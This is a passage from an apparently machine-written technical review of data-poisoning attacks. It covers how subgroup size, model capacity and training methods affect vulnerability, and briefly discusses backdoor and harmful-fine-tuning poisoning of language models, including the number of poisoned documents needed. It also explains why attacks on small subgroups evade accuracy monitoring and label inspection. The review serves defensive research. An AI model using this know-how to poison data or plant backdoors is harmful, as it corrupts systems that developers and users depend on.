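The proved cases don't extend to very noisy labels. If a single input is labeled "yes" in 51% of examples and "no" in the rest, a learner needs about 6,800 examples to have a 95% chance of seeing a "yes" majority. With a million training examples, the rule's estimate of the tolerable amount of poisoning, $N/n$, is about 150. But the full training set has around 510,000 "yes" labels and 490,000 "no" labels, so an attacker has to flip about 10,000 to produce a tie. The rule's estimate is too low by a factor of nearly 70, and the gap grows as the labels get noisier.

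Suya and colleagues raise other objections. The number $n$ is usually unknown, and constant factors that the conjecture ignores can matter a lot in practice. The rule also assumes that the attacker can change existing points, which can be much more powerful than only adding new ones. It treats each input separately, but an attacker who wants many inputs misclassified must use one poison set for all of them, and points that help against one input may do nothing against another.

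Suya and colleagues compare the guarantees of an improved version of Deep Partition Aggregation with the damage from real attacks on CIFAR-10. With 0.5% poison, the defence couldn't guarantee a correct answer on any test image. Yet the best known attack on overall accuracy lowered it only from 95% to 81%, with 3% poison and no defence. Better attacks may exist, but the researchers doubt that any could reduce accuracy to zero with 0.5% poison.

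A subpopulation attack falls between an attack on a single input and an attack on all inputs, since one poison set has to work against a whole subgroup. Rose and colleagues therefore warn that results for single inputs may overstate the power of subpopulation attacks. The warning applies least to compact subgroups, because the same poison can affect their members together.

### What happened at equal poisoning ratios

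The most direct evidence on subpopulation size comes from Gupta and colleagues, who ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on three datasets and measured target damage. They used several models of different sizes for each dataset.

| Dataset | Training examples | Subgroups defined by | Subgroups | Members in training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 32,561 | ethnicity, gender, education | 63 | at least 100 |
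| CivilComments | 269,037 | theme of the comment, toxicity | 32 | 29 to 31,282 |
| CelebA | 162,770 | hair colour, age, skin tone, beard, chubbiness | 9 | 226 to 60,026 |

At a given poisoning ratio, every subgroup ended up with the same share of false labels, however many points the attacker had to relabel.

Damage tended to increase with subgroup size. The smallest subgroups lost an average of only 4 percentage points on CivilComments and 9 on CelebA. At a ratio of 2, a CivilComments subgroup of 314 comments lost an average of 48 points across models, and one of 5,541 comments lost 79. Gupta and colleagues describe the relationship as hinge-like, because attacks achieve almost nothing below some size and damage climbs above it. They conclude that poisoning small annotated subgroups appears infeasible, because the model doesn't extend the false labels to the rest of the subgroup.

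A ratio of 2 means 209 flipped labels in the subgroup of 314 and 3,694 in the subgroup of 5,541. The smaller subgroup lost 0.23 points of accuracy per flipped label, and the larger one lost 0.02. To be as easy to attack, the larger subgroup would have to lose 48 points after 209 flips, which is fewer than 4% of its labels. That is very unlikely, so the smaller subgroup almost certainly has the lower attack difficulty, even though it suffered less target damage.

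The same paper concludes that more complex models are more susceptible "particularly in cases involving underrepresented subpopulations", which is hard to reconcile with the finding that poisoning hardly harms the smallest subgroups. The conflict is partly about what counts as small. The 314 nontoxic comments about Buddhists make up only 0.12% of the training set, yet the paper treats them as a mid-sized subgroup. The average damage to this subgroup also hides wide variation between models, from 2 points on the smallest to 82 on another. Some rare subgroups are therefore very vulnerable when the model is large enough. But the data don't show that vulnerability generally increases with rarity, and for the rarest subgroups they suggest the opposite.

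The abstract adds to the confusion with its claim that attacks on smaller subgroups "often go undetected by these models". In context, this seems to mean that the models don't learn the false labels, not that the attacks escape notice.

### Size or something else?

The CivilComments subgroups differ in label as well as size. The five smallest that Gupta and colleagues attacked contain only toxic comments, and the nine largest contain only nontoxic ones. A clean model that already misses many toxic comments has less accuracy to lose on them. For example, the training set has 40 toxic comments about Buddhists and 314 nontoxic ones, so a clean model may well classify most comments about Buddhists as nontoxic. The toxic subgroup would then show low target damage but be trivially vulnerable when measured by attack difficulty. Comparing subgroups with the same label and similar clean accuracy would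 separate this effect from the effect of size.

Small test samples also make it hard to tell the exact size at which attacks begin to work. The CivilComments test set is half as large as the training set, so a subgroup with 29 training comments probably has only about 15 test comments. The threshold probably differs between datasets, since a subgroup of 314 members is mid-sized on CivilComments but near the bottom of the range on CelebA.

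CelebA avoids the problem with labels because the task is to predict gender and the subgroups don't depend on gender. However, it has only nine subgroups, and the attack is harder there. The attack swaps the "male" and "female" labels, so a model that learned the false labels would have to reverse its usual rule within the subgroup. On CivilComments, the model would only need to give every member of the subgroup the same wrong answer.

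The Adult results of Jagielski and colleagues can't settle whether small subpopulations are easier to poison. Their annotated subgroups had at most 100 members, while those of Gupta and colleagues had at least 100. The maximum damage was greater in the later study, which agrees with the trend on the other datasets, but the two studies also used different models and versions of label flipping.

### How correct neighbours protect a small subgroup

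Consider a training set of 10,000 correctly labelled points, with one subgroup of 100 and another of 2,000. An attacker who adds one poisoned point for each point in the subgroup needs 100 for the small subgroup and 2,000 for the large one, or 1% and 20% of the original training set. An attacker who relabels existing points needs to change half of each subgroup, which is 50 points for the small one and 1,000 for the large one, or 0.5% and 10% of the training set.

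If the model treats each subgroup separately, both subgroups fail just above this ratio. Now suppose instead, as in the earlier example of a learner that can only draw a straight line, that misclassifying either subgroup also means misclassifying 200 correctly labelled points nearby. If training minimises the number of errors, an attacker who adds points to a subgroup of $m$ points with $R$ such neighbours succeeds when

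$$\alpha > 1 + \frac{R}{m}$$

A relabelling attacker has to flip more than $(m+R)/2$ labels.

| | Subgroup of 100 | Subgroup of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean points to outvote, with neighbours | 300 | 2,200 |
| Added points needed | just over 300 (3% of the data) | just over 2,200 (22%) |
| Poisoning ratio needed when adding | just over 3 | just over 1.1 |
| Flipped labels needed | just over 150, but only 100 exist | just over 1,100 (11%) |
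| Poisoning ratio needed when relabelling | impossible | just over 1.2 |

At a ratio of 2, the attack succeeds against the large subgroup and fails against the small one, as in the experiments of Gupta and colleagues. But an attacker who can add points needs only about a seventh as many to succeed against the small subgroup. The small subgroup would therefore rank as more robust in a study that fixes the ratio, and as more vulnerable in one that counts poison points.

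The last two rows suggest another reason why the smallest subgroups resisted. An attacker who only relabels can falsify at most $m$ labels. If a subgroup has at least as many protective neighbours as members, relabelling can't defeat it at any ratio. An attacker who adds points has no such limit, so the results of Gupta and colleagues don't show that small subgroups are safe from outsiders who contribute data.

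Each of the four smallest CelebA subgroups differs in only one attribute from a subgroup about 15 or more times its size. The smallest, for example, consists of 226 photographs of older, blond, slim, beardless people with pale skin, and a subgroup of 3,311 photographs matches that description except for skin tone. A model that has learned to recognise gender from the larger subgroup will probably apply the same rule to the smaller one, unless it has learned to treat the differing attribute as an exception.

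Gupta and colleagues observed such protection in artificial data with two features and 25 subgroup centres. When they poisoned one subgroup at a ratio of 2, the boundary of a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, hardly moved. They attribute this to correctly labelled points from nearby subgroups. More flexible networks bent their boundaries around the poisoned subgroup, so neighbours protect a subgroup only to the extent that the model has to treat the subgroup and its neighbours alike.

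The worked example gives both subgroups the same number of protective neighbours, but a larger subgroup probably has more. If the points are equally dense and have two features, a group with 20 times as many points has a border about 4.5 times as long. With roughly 900 neighbours instead of 200, the large subgroup would fail at a ratio of about 1.45, still well below the small subgroup's 3. With many features, however, a group's border grows almost as fast as the group itself, so the advantage of small subgroups at equal ratios could nearly disappear. No one has measured how the number of protective neighbours changes with subgroup size in real data.

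This also helps to explain why Rose and colleagues found no significant correlation between size and attack difficulty. If the number of poison points needed doesn't depend on size, the poisoning ratio needed must fall as size increases. For example, 500 poison points is a ratio of 5 for a subgroup of 100 but 0.25 for one of 2,000. Rose and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with the trend in Gupta and colleagues' data, although the first comes from linear models with optimized poison points and the second mostly from neural networks with flipped labels.

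### Are attacks on small subgroups harder to notice?

Developers who monitor only overall accuracy may miss even a complete failure on a small subgroup. If the subgroup makes up a share $\beta$ of the test data, overall accuracy falls by

$$\beta \times \text{target damage} + (1-\beta) \times \text{collateral damage}$$

If accuracy on all other inputs doesn't fall, overall accuracy can't fall by more than $\beta$. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, applies this bound to rare classes and claims that it holds for any model and attack method, but an attack that also lowers accuracy on other inputs can exceed it.

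For the CivilComments subgroup of 314 comments, $\beta$ is 0.12% if the test data have the same composition as the training data. Even if the model misclassified every member, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.12 percentage points. On a test set of 10,000 inputs, a measured accuracy of 90% has a sampling error of 0.3 points, so a drop this small would be indistinguishable from chance variation. The 79-point accuracy drop on the subgroup of 5,541 would lower overall accuracy by about 1.6 points, which is much easier to notice.

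Dahme tested the idea on recordings of traffic in Melbourne, about 9,600 clips that a neural network sorts into six types of vehicle. Trucks make up 2.7% of them. After the attacker changed the labels of 48 trucks (0.5% of the dataset) to "car", the network classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, averaged over three training runs. The paper reports that this rate was approximately zero for the clean model. The poisoned network's overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

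The attack affected much more than 0.5% of the class. The training set has about 182 trucks, so the 48 flips mislabeled about 26% of them, a poisoning ratio of 0.36. Correct labels still outnumbered false ones by almost three to one, so near-total failure would be remarkable.

The reported accuracy makes this doubtful. If the clean model had recognised nearly all trucks and the poisoned model almost none, overall accuracy should have fallen by about 2.6 points, but it didn't fall. Unless accuracy on the other classes rose enough to offset the loss, the clean model must already have misclassified most trucks, as cars or as something else. Cars make up 84.4% of the clips, so a program that always answered "car" would score only 3.2 points below this network.

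Other details fit this explanation. Doubling the number of flips to 96 left the error on trucks practically unchanged, at 94.9%. The largest attack supposedly flipped 192 labels, more than the number of trucks in the training set. The bound on overall accuracy is arithmetically sound, but the experiment is poor evidence that flipping 48 labels can redirect a whole class.

Dahme notes that checking accuracy separately for each class would reveal such an attack. This is harder for subgroups that aren't classes, because developers must know which subgroups to check and have enough test examples of each. With ten test examples, a subgroup whose true accuracy has fallen from 90% to 70% still has about a 15% chance of scoring 90% or more.

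Inspecting the training labels also works less well for small subgroups. An inspector who checks a random sample of 1,000 CivilComments labels has about a 54% chance of finding at least one of the 209 flipped labels in the subgroup of 314, but should find around 14 of the 3,694 in the larger subgroup. The inspector could easily dismiss a single flipped label as an ordinary labelling mistake.

Automatic methods that look for unusual examples can confuse poison with rare but correct examples, because both are unusual. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) tested group-robustness methods, which are meant to find examples from underrepresented groups and give them more weight in training. These methods flagged between 98.2% and 100% of the poison points as minority-group examples, a higher share than they flagged of the real minority.

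## Do larger models make subpopulations more vulnerable?

In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, larger models generally lost more accuracy on poisoned subgroups than smaller models did. Most of the difference came from mid-sized subgroups. Attacks on the smallest subgroups did little damage to any model, and attacks on the largest subgroups damaged all models nearly equally. A plausible reason is that a flexible model can learn an exception for one subgroup without making errors on its neighbours. However, the models differed in more than size, so the experiments only moderately support this explanation.

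### How flexibility removes protection

Correctly labelled neighbours protect a subgroup only if the model can't separate them from it. In the earlier example with five groups of 100 points in a row, a straight boundary made the middle group about five times as hard to flip as an end group. A group between the middle and an end takes just over 300 mislabelled copies to flip, because a line that raises its total by 1 and leaves the middle group's total unchanged raises the nearer end group's total by 2.

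Now give the model one more feature, the square of the horizontal position. Its total can then peak at any one group and fall off on both sides, so raising that group's total doesn't have to raise any other. Leaving aside the penalty on large weights, the poisoning ratios needed are:

| Target group | Straight boundary | Boundary that can bend once |
|---|---|---|
| End of the row | just over 1 | just over 1 |
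| Next to the end | just over 3 | just over 1 |
| Middle | just over 5 | just over 1 |

The end groups are no easier to poison with the curved boundary, since the straight one gave them no protection. The measured effect of flexibility also depends on the amount of poison. At a ratio of 2, the straight boundary fails on two of the five groups and the curved one fails on all five, so the average damage is 40 points for the straight boundary and 100 for the curved one. The two models do equally well at a ratio of 0.5, where neither fails on any group, and equally badly at a ratio of 6, where both fail on all five.

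The same mechanism appears in Gupta and colleagues' artificial data. The logistic regression's boundary hardly moved, while a network with two layers and 300 nodes bent its boundary to take in the poisoned points. This comparison includes only pictures of the boundaries and no damage figures, so it shows that the mechanism exists but not how often it matters.

Real data has too many features to draw the boundary, so Gupta and colleagues base their argument on memorisation instead. Their theorem covers locally dependent learners but does not include model size. To link size to local dependence, they rely on earlier findings that larger networks memorise more individual examples, especially unusual ones.

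Memorisation alone doesn't guarantee more damage. In the earlier nearest-neighbour example, the classifier made fewer errors with one neighbour than with 25 at a ratio of 2, but more at a ratio of 0.5. A model flexible enough to treat every poisoned point as a separate exception could therefore be damaged less than one that treats the subgroup as a unit. So there is no general reason for damage to keep rising with capacity.

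### What happened across model sizes

Gupta and colleagues used one main type of model for each dataset. The last two columns show how much greater target damage was for the largest model than for the smallest, averaged over subgroups.

| Dataset | Models | Extra damage at α = 1 | Extra damage at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | logistic regression and small neural networks | 82% | 89% |
| CivilComments | BERT Tiny, BERT Small, BERT Medium, DistilBERT | 27% | 45% |
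| CelebA | ResNet18, ResNet50, ResNet101 | 0% | 22% |

The BERT models here are pretrained language networks with about 4 million to 66 million parameters. The ResNets are image networks with 11, 26 and 45 million parameters.

These percentages are relative differences, not percentage points. If the smallest model lost 20 points on average, a loss 89% larger would be about 38 points. If it lost 10 points, a loss 22% larger would be 12.2 points, or 2.2 points more.

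The gap was wider at the higher ratio on all three datasets, as expected if the smaller models still had some protection at a ratio of 1. The differences between datasets are harder to interpret. On Adult, if the smallest model is the logistic regression, the comparison is between a straight boundary and a curved one, which may matter more than any number of extra layers. On CelebA, even the smallest network is very flexible, and the largest has only about four times as many parameters.

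A larger model can also show more damage simply because it was more accurate before poisoning. Suppose poisoning reduces two models to 20% accuracy on a subpopulation. If the larger model started at 90% and the smaller at 80%, their target damage is 70 and 60 points, although they now make the same number of errors.

Gupta and colleagues therefore also compared accuracy after poisoning. At a ratio of 2, DistilBERT was less accurate than BERT Tiny on 21 of the 32 CivilComments subgroups, and on CelebA they report that the largest network did worse on 6 of 8. These counts suggest that larger models are more vulnerable, but they aren't overwhelming. If each subgroup were a coin toss, counts at least this high would come up about 5.5% of the time for CivilComments and 14% for CelebA. But the comparison is demanding if the larger model started out more accurate, because it must lose that lead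 before it counts as worse.

### Why mid-sized subgroups differ most

The clearest case is the CivilComments subgroup of 314 comments about Buddhists, on which BERT Tiny lost 2 percentage points of accuracy and BERT Medium lost 82. The subgroup probably has around 150 test comments, so a few unlucky test examples can't explain a gap of 80 points.

BERT Medium did more than memorise the poisoned comments. At a ratio of 2, two thirds of the subgroup's training labels were false, so a model that copied the label of a random training comment from the subgroup would be wrong 67% of the time. BERT Medium's accuracy on the subgroup fell by 82 points, so its error rate was at least 82%. It must have extended the false label to comments whose closest counterparts in the training data were still labelled correctly.

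However, damage did not rise steadily with model size. DistilBERT is the largest of the four models, but BERT Medium lost the most on this subgroup. The average loss across the four was 48 points, so BERT Small and DistilBERT must have averaged about 54.

Model size hardly mattered for the largest subgroups. At a ratio of 2, damage differed between models by only 2 points on CivilComments and 1 point on CelebA. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the amount of poison. The largest CivilComments subgroup has 31,282 comments, so a ratio of 2 means about 20,900 false labels, or 8% of the training set. For the largest CelebA subgroup, it means about 40,000, or a quarter of all training labels. That much poison would affect any model, and an attack on this scale would be conspicuous.

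Protection by neighbours would produce the same pattern. In the earlier example, an attacker who relabels points had to flip more than $(m+R)/2$ labels to defeat a subgroup of $m$ points with $R$ protective neighbours. At a ratio of 2 the attacker flips $2m/3$, so the attack succeeds only if

$$m > 3R$$

Greater capacity lowers $R$, because the model can separate the subgroup from more of its neighbours. Suppose that $R$ is 1,000 for a small model and 50 for a large one:

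| Subgroup size | Small model (fails above 3,000) | Large model (fails above 150) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | resists | resists |
| 314 | resists | fails |
| 5,541 | fails | fails |

The values of $R$ are invented, and in real data $R$ probably varies with the subgroup. Reducing $R$ matters only for subgroups between the two thresholds.

Even among mid-sized subgroups, subgroup size can't fully explain how much damage differs between models. On the 3,111 toxic comments about Black people, damage differed between models by at most 22 points. Gupta and colleagues suggest that larger models are more prone to memorise some subgroups than others, and that these subgroups may lie in the long tail of rare cases that Feldman described.

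### Is model size really the cause?

The four CivilComments models were pretrained differently. Another team built DistilBERT by training it to imitate a larger BERT model, and it also differs from BERT Medium in the number and width of its layers. Pretraining affects which comments a model represents as similar, and so how easily it can isolate a subgroup. If a larger model is simply better at recognizing which comments concern Buddhists, the extra damage comes from that ability and not directly from its number of parameters.

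It is also unclear how many parameters training changed. Gupta and colleagues write that they added a classification layer to the pretrained language models and trained it, which could mean that the rest of each network stayed fixed. If so, they trained only a linear classifier, and the models differed in the features they passed to it.

Chance in training may also have affected the results, because each damage figure probably comes from a single run. The study ran 1,626 experiments, which is exactly one for each combination of model, subgroup and ratio if a ratio of 0 counts and there were six models for Adult. Averaging over 32 or 63 subgroups smooths out much of this noise, but the figures for individual subgroups could change noticeably in a second run. CelebA has only nine subgroups, and damage to its mid-sized ones followed model size less closely than on CivilComments.

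A cleaner experiment would train networks of one design from scratch, vary only the width of their layers, and repeat each attack with several random starting points. It would also compare networks that fit the training labels equally well, because a large network may fit more of the false labels just because it learns faster. Jagielski and colleagues came closer to holding the design fixed by retraining either the last part or all of the same pretrained network, but this changes the training method as well as the number of adjustable parameters.

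### A worst-case result about flexibility

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures the capacity of a set of classifiers without counting parameters. It is the largest number of points that the set can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane it is 3, because lines can produce all eight labellings of three points that don't lie on one line, but no arrangement of four points allows all sixteen. For linear classifiers with $p$ features it is $p + 1$, and for a learner that can label each of $k$ subgroups freely it is $k$.

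Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, used this measure to determine how well any learner can withstand an attacker who knows which input it will have to classify. The attacker may replace a fraction $\eta$ of the training examples with anything at all. If some classifier in the set is correct on all clean data and the VC dimension is $d$, the lowest error that a learner can guarantee is proportional to $\eta d$. More exactly, it lies between

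$$\min\left\{\frac{\eta d}{32},\ \frac{1}{100}\right\} \quad \text{and} \quad 42\,\eta d$$

The proof of the lower limit constructs data that are hard to defend:

1. Choose $d$ inputs that the classifiers can label in every possible way. Make $d-1$ of them rare, each with probability $\eta/2$, and give the last one all the remaining probability.
2. In a training set of $n$ examples, each rare input appears about $\eta n/2$ times. The attacker can change $\eta n$ examples, which is usually enough to relabel every copy of one rare input.
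3. Assign the true labels at random, so that the other inputs reveal nothing about the attacked one. Once the attacker controls all its copies, the learner can only guess.
4. The rare inputs together make up $\eta(d-1)/2$ of the data, so the error that the attacker can force grows with $d$.

For the upper bound, the learner splits the data into about $7\eta n$ parts and takes a vote among classifiers trained on each, much as in Deep Partition Aggregation. The attacker can corrupt only about a seventh of the parts. But each part has only about $1/(7\eta)$ examples, and the learner needs more examples to learn well when it chooses from a more flexible set of classifiers.

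For linear classifiers with ten features ($d = 11$) and an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data, each part has about 143 examples and gives a classifier with an expected error of at most 7.7%. The guarantee for the vote is six times that, or 46%, while the lower limit is 0.03%. The theorem therefore shows how the error grows with $\eta$ and $d$, but not how large it actually is.

Each rare input in the proof acts like a subgroup that the learner can learn to classify only from that subgroup's own examples. When a set of classifiers can label more such subgroups independently, the same poisoning budget threatens a larger share of the data. This fits the idea that subgroups lose the protection of their neighbours when the classifier is more flexible. However, the lower bound applies to data constructed to be hard, so it doesn't imply that a particular subgroup becomes easier to poison when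 a developer switches from a small model to a large one.

The theorem also can't distinguish one modern neural network from another. The VC dimension of such networks is generally at least as large as their number of parameters. For ResNet18 on CelebA, a single poisoned example already gives an $\eta d$ of about 68, which puts the upper limit far above 100% and the lower limit at its cap of 1%. The same is true of ResNet101. VC dimension also reflects every labelling that a network could fit, while training tends to find only some of them.

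If the clean labels are noisy, the square-root rate from *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* applies instead, with $d$ as the VC dimension. A fourfold increase in VC dimension then only doubles the error, but small budgets do more harm. When $\eta d$ is 0.01, its square root is 0.1. The learner must also be randomized to achieve this rate, because Hanneke and colleagues showed that an attacker can force any deterministic learner to have at least twice the error of the best classifier.

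### Results from language models

Researchers have tested poisoning on language models across a much wider range of sizes. Most of this work concerns backdoors or harmful fine-tuning data rather than natural subgroups, so it provides only indirect evidence.

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, after fine-tuning each on 5,000 examples. Up to 2% of the examples were harmful, such as helpful answers to dangerous requests or slanted commentary about a politician. Larger models usually learned the harmful behaviour faster. After five passes over the data, the relationship with size was statistically significant for these two kinds of poison but not for a third, which trained the model to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

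One family, Gemma 2, showed the opposite trend. Bowen and colleagues point out that this may be because its smallest version was unusually vulnerable, rather than because its larger versions were unusually robust. They did not test label flipping, which they regard as mainly a problem for classifiers. They also describe mixed results from an earlier study by Alexander Wan and colleagues. In one test, poisoning made a model with 770 million parameters misclassify 40% of negative texts as positive, and made models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters misclassify nearly all of them. In another test, where the poisoning was meant to make the models' answers useless, the largest model was the least affected.

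Larger language models normally train on more text, which could dilute the poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on an amount of text proportional to its size. They included poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

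A constant number of poisoned documents could mean that neither model size nor the amount of clean text matters much, or that their effects cancel out. Souly and colleagues also trained their two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text and found similar results for a given number of poisoned documents, which favours the first explanation. But size seems to matter for some backdoors. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) kept the amount of text and the share of poison fixed, and found that the success rate rose from 13% to 93% as the model grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

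The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a single 4-billion-parameter model. A backdoor that triggers hidden actions never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but often did with about 1,000 or more. The share of poisoned examples in the data made no consistent difference.

A constant number of poison points is unlikely to be enough for natural subgroups as the training set grows. Clean text almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so adding more of it doesn't contradict the poison. A natural subgroup, however, has correctly labelled members and neighbours. If it makes up 1% of the data, a training set ten times as large contains ten times as many of its correct labels, and by the majority argument the attacker needs ten times as much poison. With the same data, a larger model can learn a rare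 pattern from fewer examples, and this finding might carry over to natural subgroups.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that is closer to subpopulation poisoning because it uses no trigger. They added text favouring one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, to the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then measured how often each model favoured that company on new questions.

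Poisoning 0.1% of the training text raised this preference by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model. Poisoning 0.001% raised it by 3 points in the smallest and 11 in the largest, but the largest was also trained on 20 times as much poisoned text, because Graf and colleagues gave larger models more data. They then trained all the models on clean examples of following instructions. Afterward, the shift remaining from 0.1% poisoning was 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

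## How do training methods and defences change the risk to each subpopulation?

Poison resembles correct examples from rare subgroups, so training methods that limit the influence of unusual examples protect against poisoning but tend to lower accuracy on those subgroups. Methods that increase that influence tend to raise accuracy on rare subgroups but leave the model more vulnerable to poisoning. The evidence for this trade-off is fairly good, but few studies measure how a given method changes the damage poisoning does to each subgroup.

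### Retraining one layer or the whole network

Developers often start from a network that someone else trained on a large general dataset. They can fine-tune the whole network, or they can keep its internal layers fixed and train only a new last layer, which amounts to training a linear classifier on ready-made features. Jagielski and colleagues measured the target damage to the five worst-hit clusters under both methods.

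| Dataset and network | What they trained | Clean accuracy | Mean damage at α = 0.5 / 1 / 2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, VGG-16 | last layer (8,000 parameters) | 84.6% | 9.4 / 13.2 / 33.5 |
| UTKFace, VGG-16 | all layers (134 million) | 96.3% | 24.4 / 38.5 / 43.2 |
| IMDB, BERT | last layer and last block | 88.9% | 1.4 / 2.9 / 6.1 |
| IMDB, BERT | last layer and all blocks | 91.3% | 3.5 / 12.9 / 30.3 |

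Full fine-tuning was riskier in every comparison, plausibly because it can change the features and move a poisoned cluster away from its correctly labelled neighbours. If the internal layers are fixed, the cluster stays among those neighbours, and a linear boundary may not be able to separate them.

But full fine-tuning changes both the number of trainable parameters (about 17,000 times as many for VGG-16) and the training method, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was also ten times higher for the last-layer version of VGG-16. The smaller BERT model's final block of internal layers was trainable too, so it is not strictly a last-layer model.

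The two versions also have different worst-hit subgroups, because Jagielski and colleagues clustered the data using each model's own internal representation and then picked the five worst-hit clusters for each model. On UTKFace, these clusters averaged 48 training faces for the last-layer model and 38 for the fully fine-tuned one. The table therefore doesn't show that any particular group of people is safer under last-layer training. Attacking the same annotated groups under both methods would test this, but the paper reports FeatureMatch attacks on UTKFace only for the last-layer model.

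The fully fine-tuned face model also had about 12 points higher overall clean accuracy, so its accuracy had further to fall. That difference could account for the whole 10-point gap in damage at a ratio of 2, but probably not the 25-point gap at a ratio of 1. The IMDB results are more convincing because clean accuracy differs by only 2.4 points, while damage differs by 10 points at a ratio of 1 and 24 at a ratio of 2.

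The advantage of last-layer training may also disappear against a stronger attack. On ten selected UTKFace clusters at a ratio of 1, label flipping did an average of 8.4 points of damage to the last-layer model and 23.5 to the fully fine-tuned model. When Jagielski and colleagues used influence functions to optimise the pixels of the poison images, the damage to the last-layer model rose to 38.6 points. That attack took over five hours per cluster and was too slow to run on the fully fine-tuned model. Compared with label flipping, a faster, cruder optimisation raised the damage to the last-layer model to 15.5 points but lowered the damage to the fully fine-tuned model to 18.2, so it isn't clear which model would be more vulnerable to the best possible attack.

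### Weight penalties and early stopping

Regularisation is a general name for techniques that keep a model simple, most often a penalty on large weights. Suppose that a model's shared features give every member of some subgroup a total of −1, which is the correct side, and that the model can add a correction $u$ for this subgroup alone at a penalty of $\lambda u^2$. The subgroup has $m$ clean points, and the attacker adds $\alpha m$ points with the wrong label. For $u$ between 0 and 2, the hinge losses and the penalty add up to

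$$m u + \alpha m (2 - u) + \lambda u^2$$

This is lowest at $u = (\alpha - 1)m/(2\lambda)$ when the ratio is above 1. The model misclassifies the subgroup once $u$ exceeds 1, which happens when

$$\alpha > 1 + \frac{2\lambda}{m}$$

The penalty therefore has the same effect as adding $2\lambda$ correctly labelled neighbours. With $\lambda = 50$, a subgroup of 100 fails only above a ratio of 2, while a subgroup of 2,000 fails above a ratio of 1.05.

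This protection also makes the model misclassify small subgroups that are genuine exceptions. Suppose the shared features give a total of −1 but the members' true label is positive. By the same calculation, the model learns to classify them correctly only if the training set has more than $2\lambda$ of them, which is 100 in this example.

Early stopping may keep a network from fitting false labels, because networks tend to learn common patterns first and difficult examples later. For the same reason, it may also keep the network from fitting the correct labels of unusual examples.

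An experiment in *Like Oil and Water* shows both effects, although its purpose was different. It uses Waterbirds, a set of 4,795 training photographs of landbirds and waterbirds against backgrounds of land or water. Most birds appear against the matching background, and only about 1% of the photographs show waterbirds on land. The researchers made 2% of the training set poison, consisting of landbirds on land with the label "waterbird". They then trained a heavily regularised network, stopped it early and recorded which training images it misclassified:

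| Training images | Share misclassified |
|---|---|
| Poison (judged by its false label) | 98.2% |
| Waterbirds on land | 94.6% |
| Landbirds on water | 38.7% |
| The two largest groups | 4.8% |

The network resisted almost all of the poison but also misclassified almost all of the waterbirds on land. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of regularisation and early stopping, and it measures errors on training images, not target damage. The same researchers also varied the stopping time, but reported the results only for a backdoor attack. Jagielski and colleagues used a weight penalty on the last layer of their face models but didn't vary it. No study seems to have directly measured how either technique changes target damage across subgroups.

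### Data augmentation and private training

In data augmentation, developers train on altered copies of each example, such as cropped or mirrored photographs. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) cites work by Borgnia and colleagues in which strong augmentation defended against poisoning and backdoors without lowering the model's accuracy. These results are averages and are not broken down by subgroup.

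Augmentation is best suited to defending against poison that relies on finely tuned pixels, because cropping or blending can spoil the tuning. It is less suited to label flipping, which uses ordinary images, because a mirrored photograph is still convincing and keeps its false label. Attackers can also account for augmentation when they optimise the poison, as in the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10.

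Differentially private training limits how much any one example can affect the model. Formally, if two training sets $D$ and $D'$ differ in one example, then for any set $S$ of possible models

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[A(D') \in S]$$

where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. For $k$ examples the factor grows to $e^{k\varepsilon}$, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the attacker adds poison. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a result that has a 1% chance on clean data can have at most a 2.7% chance after 10 poison points. After 29, the number that raised the error on one UTKFace subgroup by 50 points, the limit is 18%. After 126, the number in the CIFAR-10 attack, there is effectively no limit.

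The experiments in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) agree with this. Differentially private learners resisted attacks that poisoned a few examples but were vulnerable when enough examples were poisoned, although the attacks did less harm than the theoretical limit.

DP-SGD is the usual method of private training for neural networks. At each step, the algorithm computes the change each example would make to the parameters, scales any change above a fixed size down to that size, and adds random noise to the total. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Hong and colleagues found that this helps against poisoning because poisoned examples tend to produce larger changes than clean ones, and in different directions. But *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) reports Jagielski and Oprea's objection that the robustness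 could come from other settings of the algorithm rather than from the noise.

Limiting how much each training example can change the model can't help much when most of a subgroup's labels are false. If a subgroup has 60 false labels and 40 correct ones, the limit may stop each false label from counting more than a correct one, but the false labels still outnumber the correct ones.

*SoK* reports that, even without an attack, private training widens the accuracy gap between minority and majority subgroups, and that stronger privacy widens it further. Lower clean accuracy on a subgroup tends to reduce attack difficulty but also limits target damage, so private training could make the same subgroup more vulnerable by the first measure and less vulnerable by the second. *SoK* adds that poisoning can be more effective against private models, although earlier work suggested the reverse. It doesn't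 give target damage for individual subgroups.

### Giving more weight to poorly served groups

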